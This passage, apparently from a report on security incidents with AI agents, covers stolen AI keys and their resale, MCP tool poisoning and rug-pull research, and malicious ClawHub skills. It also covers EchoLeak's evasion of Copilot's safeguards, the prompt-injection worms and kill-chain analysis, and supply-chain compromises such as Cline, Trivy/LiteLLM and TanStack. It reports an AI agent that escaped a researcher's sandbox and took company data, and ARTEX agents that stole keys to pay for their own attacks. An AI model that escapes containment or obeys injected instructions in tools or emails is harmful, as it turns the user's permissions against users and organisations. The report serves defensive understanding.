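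The intruder took business contacts, account histories, and summaries and excerpts of sales calls and support conversations. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported no evidence that anyone had accessed the company's production services or the application data there. An independent forensics firm later confirmed that the incident had affected only sales and support data. Either the sales tool had no connection that let the agent go further, or the agent didn't find one.

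The intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from the isolated environment where a security researcher was testing it. The researcher came forward after reading the first notice and told WorkOS that they had deleted the data and shared it with nobody. The agent ran on ARTEX, which Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes as an open-source framework whose AI agents plan and carry out attacks largely on their own. ARTEX was built for authorised security testing, but criminals also use it.

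### Why thieves want AI keys

AI providers usually charge by use, so anyone with a stolen key can run models at its owner's expense. Security companies call this LLMjacking. Thieves can also sell access to the models by subscription, whereas with a stolen customer database they have to find a buyer or extort the owner. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Business Standard that resellers sell access through intermediary services known as "transfer stations", often at a steep discount. Developers' accounts are especially valuable because companies may give them high spending limits and broad permissions to encourage experiments.

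*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) distinguishes groups that break into companies from those that run "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and resell it. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that one mixer, Jet Night, offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google's analysts believe Jet Night could make a profit at that price only with stolen keys. The price alone would be weak evidence, but they also found a thief supplying Jet Night with keys from a company that was left with a bill of nearly $1 million.

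Read and McCarthy followed two companies' keys after a breach at one of the October platforms, which they do not name. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested each key with a single request, in a sweep that also tried other organisations' keys. For days afterwards, the keys received only occasional calls, apparently to check that they still worked. Heavy use of the first key began after four days. The second appeared after seven days in what looked like a resale pool, Infobae reports. A platform that warned its customers within a day or two could therefore have prevented most of the cost.

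Once heavy use starts, there is much less time to react. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* reports that in May 2026 the security company CrowdStrike saw an enormous burst of requests, many apparently from a reseller's customers.

| Stolen access | Calls to AI models | Time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First key followed by Wiz | About 800,000 | 30 hours | Over $100,000 for both Wiz keys together |
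| Second key followed by Wiz | About 1.7 million | 13 hours | Included above |
| Keys supplied to Jet Night | Over 500,000 | Under 8 hours | Nearly $1 million |
| CrowdStrike's case | Nearly 200,000 | 2 minutes | Not given |

The number of calls is a poor guide to the financial damage because the price of a call depends on the model and on how much text the request contains. The Jet Night case works out at up to about $2 a call. Roughly 1.7 million successful calls were made with the two Wiz keys, so if their total cost was close to $100,000, each call cost about 6 cents on average.

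Railway's database logs are good evidence that the attacker wanted AI keys. According to iTnews, they showed that the attacker had searched for variables with names matching AI providers' keys and had favoured customers with many stored variables. Railway estimates the unauthorised use at $740,000. Cooper and colleagues believe that the attacker meant to sell the keys for distillation, which means querying a commercial model on a large scale to train another model on its answers. The logs don't show what buyers did with the keys, and Railway has not established whether the attacker ran the resale services involved.

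Some thieves use the keys themselves. Amazon found a campaign in October and early November 2026 in which agents running on ARTEX stole keys from exposed AI applications, checked them and added them to a shared pool. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents then used the pooled keys for the model calls they needed to find more keys. Amazon learned this because the agents sent requests containing their own records to its decoy servers.

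These stores hold other things worth stealing besides AI access. Read and McCarthy mention an unconfirmed social media claim that thieves used keys stored at Railway to take about $371,000 in cryptocurrency. Most of the known stolen connections at Composio were to GitHub, and the attacker's motive is unknown.

The owner of a stolen AI key may have to pay for the thief's usage. Customers of OpenCode Console, which manages keys for several AI providers, reported unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000 after an attack on 16 October, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). After the Railway breach, Amazon and Google began refunding victims under their fraud policies, while OpenAI reviewed claims individually. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, kept to its no-refund policy.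 Railway promised to cover any charges the providers did not refund.

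## How can a plugin or a piece of text misuse an agent's permissions?

The attackers in the Composio and Railway incidents had to copy a key before they could use it. An attacker who gets an agent to read hostile text doesn't need to copy a key, because the agent already has access and may use it on the attacker's behalf. The text can come with a tool the user installed or in something the user asked the agent to read.

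### One stream of text

The engineer's one-sentence request is a small part of what the model receives. Li and Gao (2025) explain in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* that the agent software also sends standing instructions from the software's maker, a list of tools with their descriptions, and the conversation so far, including the results of earlier tool calls. Nothing inside the model separates instructions from data, as David C pointed out, so a sentence in a customer's email or in a tool's description can also steer the model.

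Developers label these parts and train models to give the user's words more weight than a stranger's. This training makes a model likely to follow the labels but can't guarantee that it will.

The software around the model could catch the mistake but often doesn't. Li and Gao tested four agent applications (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) and found that the applications ran the tool the model named without independently checking the choice. They even called tools that were no longer on the list and appeared only in the conversation history.

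By default, these applications ask the user to confirm each call, though they also offer an automatic mode. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes human approval as the main defence in MCP systems, and often the only one. It depends on the user noticing what is wrong, but some applications can hide the details of a call, including the values the model passes to the tool, which may contain stolen data.

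### A malicious tool description

Every tool comes with a short description, which the model uses to learn what the tool does and when to use it. In tool poisoning, the tool's author adds other instructions for the model to this description. The engineer may never see them, because some applications list only the names of her servers. The model receives the description with every request, even if she never uses the tool.

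Suppose an engineer installs a tool that converts time zones, and its description includes an instruction for the model to send the contents of a settings file with each conversion. The model reads the file through a legitimate file-reading tool and passes the contents to the converter, whose author receives them. The converter has no access to the engineer's files and doesn't need any, because the model reads them using her access.

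*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) reports that the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a similar attack, in which a "Fact of the Day" tool could extract a user's entire WhatsApp history. The paper also cites MCPTox, a benchmark with 1,312 malicious test cases built around 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time on o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model. Its skill at following instructions made it more vulnerable, because the attacks consist of instructions.

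A hostile tool can also put instructions in its replies, which the model reads as the result of its own action. The program in *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first rewrote a tool's name and description until a test agent chose the tool often. It then rewrote the tool's replies, using the record of each failed attempt to find where the agent had ignored the hostile instruction. The program needed no access to the model's internals.

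The researchers ran the attack in an isolated test environment with 95 everyday tasks and 527 tools. The program tuned its attack against GLM-4.6, and the researchers then tried the finished tools on four other models. A separate language model judged whether each attack had fully succeeded. The table gives the results as percentages of the tasks tested.

| Model | Malicious tool called in the data-theft test | Data stolen | Files or settings changed | Task derailed |
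|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 95.1 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 81.1 | 35.1 | 28.9 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.6 | 18.9 | 23.7 | 48.8 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 40.5 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 | 64.9 | 0 | 0 | 22.0 |

Li and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 74.4% on GLM-4.6 and 24.5% on the other four models. These averages include derailment, in which the agent picks the wrong tools or stops early. Derailment wastes the user's time but gives the attacker no access. For data theft alone, the average on the other four models is about 16%.

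Tuning made most of the difference. When the attacking program wrote the tool in a single attempt, the tool stole data from GLM-4.6 in only 2.4% of tasks. So a test that uses a few hand-written attacks can make a model look much safer than it would be against an attacker who keeps tuning the tool. The tools stole no data from GPT-5, which is encouraging, but nobody had tuned them against that model. GPT-5 also called the malicious tool in about two-thirds of the theft tests, so it resisted by ignoring the tool's replies. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

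### A tool that changes after approval

Even a careful review before installation shows the engineer only what a tool does at that time. A remote MCP server runs on its owner's computers, so the owner can change its tools without accessing hers. Her agent software loads the new tool descriptions the next time it restarts. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a tool becomes malicious after users already trust it.

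A tool that changes after a user approves it can misuse the permission she gave the earlier version. If she let a scheduling tool read her calendar, the changed tool can still read it, and the data goes to whoever now controls the server, who may not be the original author. Li and Gao found that sample settings on one public registry, a site that lists MCP servers, could expose server owners' access tokens. Some registries also linked to abandoned names on code-hosting sites, which an attacker could claim.

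In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often servers change, using all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had kept the same identifier while their description or destination changed. Most of these servers had a new description, and developers rewrite descriptions for many innocent reasons.

A smaller group of 370 servers (4.2%) looks more like a rug pull, because they had kept their registered names but moved to an address on a different host. Kraishan does not claim that any were malicious and expects that most of the moves were routine. But the protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed the server, so they can't tell a routine move from a takeover.

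These figures miss the most important changes, those to individual tools, because the registry stores a description of each server but not of its tools. A server could therefore add a hostile instruction to a tool without leaving any trace in the registry. Of the servers that changed, at least half first did so on the day they appeared, so a review can soon be out of date.

### How common are dangerous MCP servers?

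Some researchers, such as Kraishan and Li and Gao, look for dangerous servers by scanning published code and listings. Others connect to live servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers through search engines for internet-connected systems and checked whether each required a credential. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) called the tools of 414 live servers to see how they behaved. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) instead sorted the tools of 1,360 servers by what an attacker could do with them.

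| Study | Servers examined | Signs of malicious tools | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 | No overt tool poisoning | About 6.8% exposed without authentication; about 0.2% with overly broad permissions |
| Li and Gao | Listings of 67,057 from six registries, with code checks on four of the six | 18 with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions | 833 with exploitable flaws |
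| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live | Not measured | 40.55% without authentication |
| Padilla | 414 live | 47 flagged for tool poisoning | 91.8% without OAuth |
| *Parasites in the Toolchain* | 1,360 | Not measured | 27.2% with at least one tool useful in an attack |

The two scanners looked for different things, so their counts of malicious tools may not conflict. Kraishan found none in 14,353 servers after searching tool descriptions for hidden instructions of the kind used in published attacks, a method that would have missed disguised ones. Padilla reported 47 in 414 servers. That scanner also sent each server a fake tool definition and checked whether it appeared in a later reply. A badly written server that repeats its input could fail that test even if its author meant no harm, so the 47 are better read as servers with a possible weakness than as attackers.

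Automated scanners also raise many false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged only 56% of them to be real, and only 17% in the class where an attacker's input could run as a command. The percentages in the table for that study already allow for these errors, but raw counts from other scanners may be too high for the same reason.

The highest figure for authentication is the easiest to misread, because a server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token. Padilla counted servers that let anyone call their tools without a credential in only one round of tests, and found 106 out of 464, or about 23%. Zhou and colleagues found a higher share in a much larger set of live servers. Kraishan's lower figure covers a different population, since the registry includes many servers that run only on a user's own computer.

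An open server lets an attacker bypass the agent and call the tools directly. How much this matters depends on what the tools can reach. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them. But Padilla counted 687 tools on live servers that advertised the ability to run commands on the server's computer and required no authentication.

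Requiring OAuth doesn't guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one, some of which could let an attacker take over a user's account. They could test only these 119 out of 2,428 servers. They had to exclude 316 behind strict company access controls, so the tested group was probably less secure than average.

Few servers alone pose the danger that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". *Parasites in the Toolchain* identifies 121 servers with a tool that takes in outside content, 149 with one that reads private data and 89 with one that can send data out over the network, but only two with all three. An agent usually gains all three capabilities only when a user connects it to several servers.

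The share of tools that can change outside systems, not just read from them, is also growing. Acharya and Gupta cite a study of 177,436 tools in which it rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

The official MCP registry showed little sign of deliberate attack, but criminals had already uploaded many malicious tools to another marketplace, ClawHub, which distributes skills for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to services such as WhatsApp and Slack. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that in early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub.

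Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, The Hacker News (2026) reported in February. All but six belonged to a campaign that Koi called ClawHavoc. These skills looked like ordinary tools, such as a cryptocurrency tracker or a video summariser, but came with instructions to install a supposed prerequisite. This was Atomic Stealer, malware that collects saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Apple computers. This part of the attack deceived the user and could have worked without an AI model.

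*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes other skills that told the agent itself to search the usual places on the user's disk for credentials and send them out. The thieves took keys for AI models and private keys for logging in to servers, so one bad skill could give them access to many other systems.

In these cases, attackers could misuse every permission the agent had. Unit 42 explains that nothing separates a skill's instructions from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through any account where the agent is already signed in. A compromised software package can similarly run hostile code, but a skill can do harm through instructions in plain English, so *ASTELD* considers ordinary code scanners insufficient.

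Published counts of the malicious skills range from 341 to 1,184, partly because ClawHub grew quickly and later scans had more skills to check. It had 2,857 skills at the time of Koi's audit, more than 10,700 at the time of a later scan, and over 56,000 by the time *Beware of Agentic Botnets* was published in July 2026.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) attributes the figure of 824 malicious skills to an update by Koi, but *ASTELD* credits it to another security company, Bitdefender, which scanned the 10,700 skills. If *ASTELD* is right, about 8% of the skills in that scan were malicious, compared with 12% in Koi's first audit. According to Unit 42, Bitdefender had earlier reported that about 17% of skills from the platform's first few weeks were malicious. The share of malicious skills in the marketplace can therefore fall even as their number rises.

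Differences in method probably explain the highest count better than growth does. That count comes from the security company Antiy, which had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to the campaign by 5 February, only four days after Koi's disclosure. *ClawHub Security Signals* is about scanners that reach different verdicts on the same skills, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that the scanning service VirusTotal found "hundreds" with malicious characteristics among 3,016.

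Even an exact count of malicious skills would be a poor measure of how many attackers or victims there were. Antiy traced the 1,184 skills it counted to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* adds that attackers inflated their skills' download counts and ratings to rank above genuine ones, so the marketplace's statistics can't show how many people installed the malicious skills.

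### EchoLeak: from an email into company data

If an agent reads messages from outside, an attacker can target it without persuading anyone to install anything. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw that allowed this in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and documents. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

The attack began with an email to an employee. It looked like ordinary business correspondence and had no malicious attachment, and the employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the attacker's email along with internal files. The model's input then contained both the attacker's instructions and the company's data.

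*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an email led Copilot to include confidential information in its answer to an employee. The answer was written so that the employee's application automatically sent the information to an outside server when it displayed the answer. The attacker obtained the data by misusing Copilot's permission to read whatever the employee could read.

Copilot could not send email on its own, but its answers appeared in an application that could load content from the web, which was enough to carry data out. When a company checks what an agent can send, it has to include the software that displays the agent's output.

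Microsoft had put three safeguards on this path, and the researchers got past all of them. One was a classifier that looked for injected instructions, and another removed outside links from Copilot's answers. The third allowed the application to load content only from approved addresses, but one of those addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that would forward a request to any other site. Each safeguard made the attack harder, but none did what Reddy and Gujral recommend, which is to keep outside email away from internal files.

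Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It worked against a product that companies were using, but researchers carried it out, and there are no known victims. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar earlier flaw in the same product, discovered in February 2024, in which an email caused Copilot to collect sensitive information from the inbox and hide it in a link. The user had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak needed no click.

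Researchers found a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. It affected users who had connected the feature to Gmail. A crafted email could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive information and send it to an attacker by including it in a web address the agent visited. The request came from the service's computers, not the user's, so the user's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its network. This flaw was also fixed before anyone reported a campaign against real users.

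### A leak without an injection

An agent's tools can leak data between companies even when nobody has tried to deceive a model. Asana, which makes project-management software, launched an MCP server in 2025 so that customers' agents could work with their tasks and projects. In June it found a bug that could have exposed one company's data to the server's users at other companies, and it took the server offline while fixing it.

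In this case, Asana's server held data for many customers, and an ordinary software bug broke the separation between them. No attacker or hostile text was involved, so a perfect filter for prompt injection would have made no difference. The fault lay entirely with the supplier, and the only restriction a customer could have put on its own agent that would have helped was to give it less to read.

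Zhou and colleagues found an even simpler fault in one of the open servers they examined. A company had built the server for internal use and forgotten to require authentication. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers reported the fault to the company.

### From one agent to the next

An injected instruction can travel further if one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Suppose the engineer's company uses one agent to read customers' email and a second to write code. The first agent reads an email containing an injected instruction and summarises it for the second. If the instruction survives in the summary, the second agent receives it from a source that its developers told it to trust. The second agent can also change the company's code, which the first agent cannot do.

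A model may leave the hostile sentence out of its summary, which stops it from spreading. An attacker can make this less likely by including an instruction to copy the text into whatever the model writes next. The text then works like a computer worm, which copies itself from one machine to another.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in the laboratory in March 2024. It targeted email assistants. The hostile message stayed in the victim's stored mail, and when the assistant retrieved that message to help write a new email, it copied the message into the outgoing text. In October 2024, another laboratory demonstration, Prompt Infection, passed instructions from agent to agent within one system.

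The AgentFlayer demonstration from August 2025 is closer to the engineer's situation. A malicious ticket in the issue tracker Jira reached the coding assistant Cursor, which then leaked credentials.

Brodt and colleagues argue that such attacks now resemble malware more than simple tricks, and they divide them into seven stages:

1. Initial access: the hostile text reaches the model.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something that its training or instructions forbid.
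3. Reconnaissance: the model reports which files, tools and other agents it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text stays in the agent's memory or in a document that the agent will read again.
5. Command and control: the agent fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they wanted, such as stolen data or a payment.

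An attack can skip stages. EchoLeak, for example, involved no lateral movement in the paper's analysis. The paper applies the scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and finds that later attacks tended to pass through more stages. The abstract counts at least 21 that reached four or more stages, while the introduction gives 15. The paper's list of cases fits 21 better.

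Eleven of the 36 cases included lateral movement. In four of these, the attack misused the application's own permissions rather than passing through shared content to another agent or application. The cases were chosen for their prominence and mix demonstrations with real incidents, so the trend shows what attacks can do, not how often criminals carry them out. Researchers may also have moved on to longer attacks because the short ones were no longer new.

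Spread is hardest to stop when the agents belong to different organisations. If the engineer's company runs both agents, it can switch them off and search their records for the hostile text. If the second agent belongs to a customer who reads the ticket, the engineer's company can't switch off that agent or search its records. Reid and colleagues separate these two cases in their analysis of multi-agent systems because some failures arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls apply.

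## How do compromised packages spread through AI coding tools?

Malicious code in a software package works more reliably than an injected instruction, because a computer runs the code, while each model that reads the instruction may ignore it. Between February and June 2026, attackers altered packages and build tools that AI companies relied on. Several times, they used credentials stolen from one project to alter the next.

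### How a package worm spreads

Suppose the engineer's agent needs a library and installs it from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Many packages include a script that runs during installation. The script has the engineer's permissions, so a malicious script can copy her GitHub token and the cloud keys in her settings files. If she also publishes packages, it can copy the token that npm accepts as proof of her identity. An attacker can use that token to release new versions of her packages that contain the same script, which puts everyone who installs them at the same risk. Malware that repeats this process automatically is called a worm.

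Build servers, which automatically test, package and release a company's code, are even better targets than laptops. They install packages many times a day with nobody watching, and they often hold the publishing credentials.

The registry is unlikely to detect such a worm, because each new version arrives with a maintainer's valid key, just as a routine update does. The security company FalconFeeds, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), points out that the worm exploits no flaw in npm or GitHub.

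Most people who install packages never publish any, so a worm needs many installations to keep going. Suppose one in 200 people who install a package can publish another one. If 1,000 people install each hostile version before the registry removes it, each version reaches about five new maintainers and the outbreak grows. If the registry removes each version after 100 installations, each reaches an average of 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. Nobody has published the real rates. The security company CloudSEK warned in Business Standard that stolen credentials can stay valid for weeks or months. A thief who has kept some can therefore start a new outbreak after the registry has removed the hostile versions.

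### What AI coding tools add

An AI coding tool is an agent that reads and changes the code in a repository. Many of these tools load settings stored in the repository so that everyone on a project shares them, and some settings can start a program. A developer who downloads a stranger's code is usually fairly safe until she installs or runs something. But if the repository contains a malicious setting, opening the repository in a tool that loads these settings can be enough to run the attacker's program.

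The Hacker News reports that in June 2026 the security company StepSecurity found a change to a Microsoft project that planted settings for three AI coding tools (Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor) and for Microsoft's code editor, VS Code.

| Tool | What starts the hostile program | Does a model have to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A setting that takes effect when a session starts | No |
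| Gemini CLI | A setting that takes effect when a session starts | No |
| VS Code | A task that runs when someone opens the folder | No |
| Cursor | A written instruction that presents the program as a required setup step | Yes |

Only the Cursor file is a prompt injection. For the other three, the tool starts the program itself, so even a model that ignored every hostile instruction would offer no protection. The weakness isn't new, since the VS Code task doesn't involve AI, but AI coding tools have given attackers more places to exploit it.

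These tools also put valuable keys to AI providers on developers' machines. According to Business Standard, CloudSEK found such keys among the credentials stolen in a campaign that began in March 2026, alongside the usual cloud keys and publishing credentials.

Agents may also install packages that no person has looked at. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies and sorts the use of coding tools into six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5. At level 3, an agent installs packages and runs commands while a person supervises and approves individual commands or risky steps. At level 4, the person reviews only the finished work, such as a proposed code change. By then any installation script has already run, so rejecting the change cannot protect the credentials.

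Jha and colleagues also note that models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for an agent to install it. (In 2026 an Anthropic test agent published a malicious package after reading setup instructions that named a missing one, SC Media (2026) reports.)

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool that has reached five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent to sort the bug reports and requests, called issues, on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run commands while analysing it. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of what followed, confirms that text in an issue's title could get the agent to run an outsider's code.

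The agent had limited permissions on GitHub. It could read the public repository and write to issues. But its job shared a cache (a store of files that later jobs can reuse) with the job that built Cline's nightly test release. An outsider who controlled the agent could put altered files in the cache for the release job to run, and that job had Cline's publishing credentials.

Only the first step of this attack depended on a model. The issue title could turn the agent into a confused deputy, which gave an outsider somewhere to run code. The altered cache, stolen credential and tampered release would have worked the same way if a careless maintainer had run that code by hand. Separate reviews of the agent's permissions and the release job would have missed this path, because the agent had no right to publish anything and the release job had no visible connection to strangers' issues.

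Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and describes his difficulty reporting it in *Clinejection* (2026). Khan sent Cline the details on 1 January, tried several more times to reach someone, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page it used to check showed no active tokens because the page didn't list the exposed one.

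The next day, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced all of its credentials. On 17 February, someone used the one token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours.

The tampered version installed OpenClaw, the assistant whose skill marketplace had recently filled with malware, and changed nothing else. Rizwan calls the effect benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. But people who updated one agent got a second one they hadn't asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a blog's figure of about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines could be lower, since one machine can download a package more than once.

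The headline also overstates how certain the route is. Rizwan confirms the flaw, the exposed token and the unauthorised release, but doesn't establish how the release's publisher got the token. Khan found suspicious failures in the release job between 31 January and 3 February that fit an altered cache, and considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in. The AI Incident Database (2026) states that Khan tested the attack only on a copy of the repository, which would rule out those tests as the cause of the failures. The prompt injection is therefore the likely start of this attack, but nobody has proved it.

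### From a security scanner to a supplier of training data

Whoever held Cline's token did little with it. A month later, the criminal group TeamPCP used stolen publishing rights to collect more credentials and reached companies several steps away from where it started.

The compromise began with Trivy, Aqua Security's free scanner, which developers run on their build servers to check software for known vulnerabilities. According to Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), someone exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub automation in late February and stole a powerful access token. The security company Integrity360 (2026) attributes this step to an autonomous AI bot called hackerbot-claw, but Aqua doesn't mention a bot. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some.

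On 19 March, the attacker used the remaining access to release a tampered version of Trivy and to change the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build service. Build instructions usually refer to such a component by a version label, which its owner can move to different code. The attacker moved 76 of the component's 77 labels to malicious code, so companies that had changed nothing began to run it. The code copied credentials and then ran the normal scan, so the results looked right.

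Aqua contained the attack in about three hours, although some of the tampered code remained available until the next morning. On 22 March the attacker returned, published more tampered versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua has found no sign that the attack affected its paid products. It builds them on separate systems and adopts changes from the free version only after a delay and a review.

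The malware in the scanner carried TeamPCP's name. Aqua says this could be a false flag, but considers the attribution plausible because the code and methods resemble the group's earlier work.

One of Trivy's users was LiteLLM, an open-source library and gateway that lets a program call many companies' AI models in the same way. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer believe that the tampered scanner ran in their build system and copied the credentials for publishing LiteLLM (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). The build system fetched Trivy without specifying an exact version. All its steps shared one environment that contained long-lived publishing credentials, so the scanner could read them even though it had no need to publish anything.

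On 24 March, the attacker uploaded two tampered versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, the main registry for Python code. The code in LiteLLM's public repository was clean, so a developer who inspected it before installing the package would have found nothing wrong. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

A model gateway is a good target for theft because it needs keys for each AI provider its owner uses. The tampered versions searched for environment variables, cloud credentials and database passwords. Some victims may not have known they used LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* warns that agent frameworks and MCP servers could have installed it automatically as a dependency. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it fixed the exact versions of its packages.

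*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Snyk that LiteLLM typically gets millions of downloads a day. Even at one million a day, the 40-minute compromise would have covered about 28,000 downloads, though an unknown share of them would have been of an older, clean version.

Among AI companies, Mercor has the best-documented harm. It pays experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples. According to Nolan, it was unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, but researchers at Wiz believed TeamPCP had begun working with the group.

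After the breach, Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations and that one class action covered more than 40,000 people. Within weeks, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, as Bindley (2026) reported in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. The most serious loss for Mercor's customers would be the theft of the AI labs' training methods, but reports of that theft are unconfirmed.

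Estimates of the campaign's total size are rough. Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that at least 1,000 business environments were affected and lists build tools from Checkmarx, another security company, among the compromised components. That is consistent with Mercor's "thousands", but Minimus sells security products, and Mercor had reason to present itself as one victim among many.

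### Mini Shai-Hulud and OpenAI's certificates

Integrity360 reports that TeamPCP also released a self-spreading worm in the days between the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks. A larger worm campaign, called Mini Shai-Hulud, followed. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026), the security company Socket traced the campaign back to 29 April and suspected TeamPCP was behind it. It attacked packages on both npm and PyPI, including some related to the business-software company SAP.

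In May the campaign hit TanStack, a family of widely used JavaScript libraries. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). A person reviewing the versions as they appeared would have had about four seconds for each.

Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) describes an attack on TanStack that took a route much like the one at Cline, with an altered cache carrying hostile code from an outsider's job into a trusted one. The code took a temporary publishing token from the build machine's memory, so the attacker could publish packages under TanStack's trusted identity without needing an old token that someone had forgotten to revoke. LiteLLM and Cline both switched to temporary credentials after their incidents. These are much less useful to a thief who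 wants to store or sell them, but they don't stop code already running inside the release process from using them.

According to SC Media's summary of an OWASP report, this wave affected more than 170 packages with over 518 million downloads. The download figure appears to measure the packages' popularity, and probably far fewer people installed a tampered version.

Two of the affected computers belonged to OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware used them to reach some of the company's internal code repositories and took a limited amount of credential material. Working with an outside forensics firm, OpenAI found no evidence that the attacker had accessed user data, altered its software or used the stolen credentials.

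The repositories also contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its applications for macOS, Windows, iOS and Android. Operating systems check these signatures to confirm who made a program, so a thief with the certificates might have been able to pass off malware as ChatGPT. The compromise of two laptops might therefore have put every computer that trusted OpenAI's signature at risk. OpenAI found no malware signed this way, but it replaced the certificates as a precaution, and everyone using its Mac applications had to update them by 12 June.

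OpenAI could have revoked the Mac certificate immediately, but macOS might then have blocked new downloads and first launches of OpenAI's genuine applications. Instead, the company arranged for new programs signed with the old certificate to fail notarization, a separate check that macOS requires by default. This gave users about a month to update and made a convincing fake much harder to distribute.

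After an earlier incident involving Axios, another popular library, OpenAI had begun to introduce a setting that refuses newly published packages. OpenAI says the setting would have blocked the download, but it hadn't yet reached the two infected computers.

### Miasma at Red Hat and Microsoft

In mid-May TeamPCP published the worm's code, so other criminals could build their own versions. Within weeks, one variant, Miasma, appeared at the software company Red Hat. The release also made a resemblance to TeamPCP's malware weaker evidence that TeamPCP was responsible for an attack.

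Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that malware in an unnamed VS Code extension compromised a GitHub account. Extensions run with all the user's permissions, as Khan points out, and often have access to credentials and source code. On 29 May the attacker used the account to put malicious code into Red Hat packages, and 32 compromised packages reached npm. The attacker also altered configuration files to infect other developers who opened the same directories.

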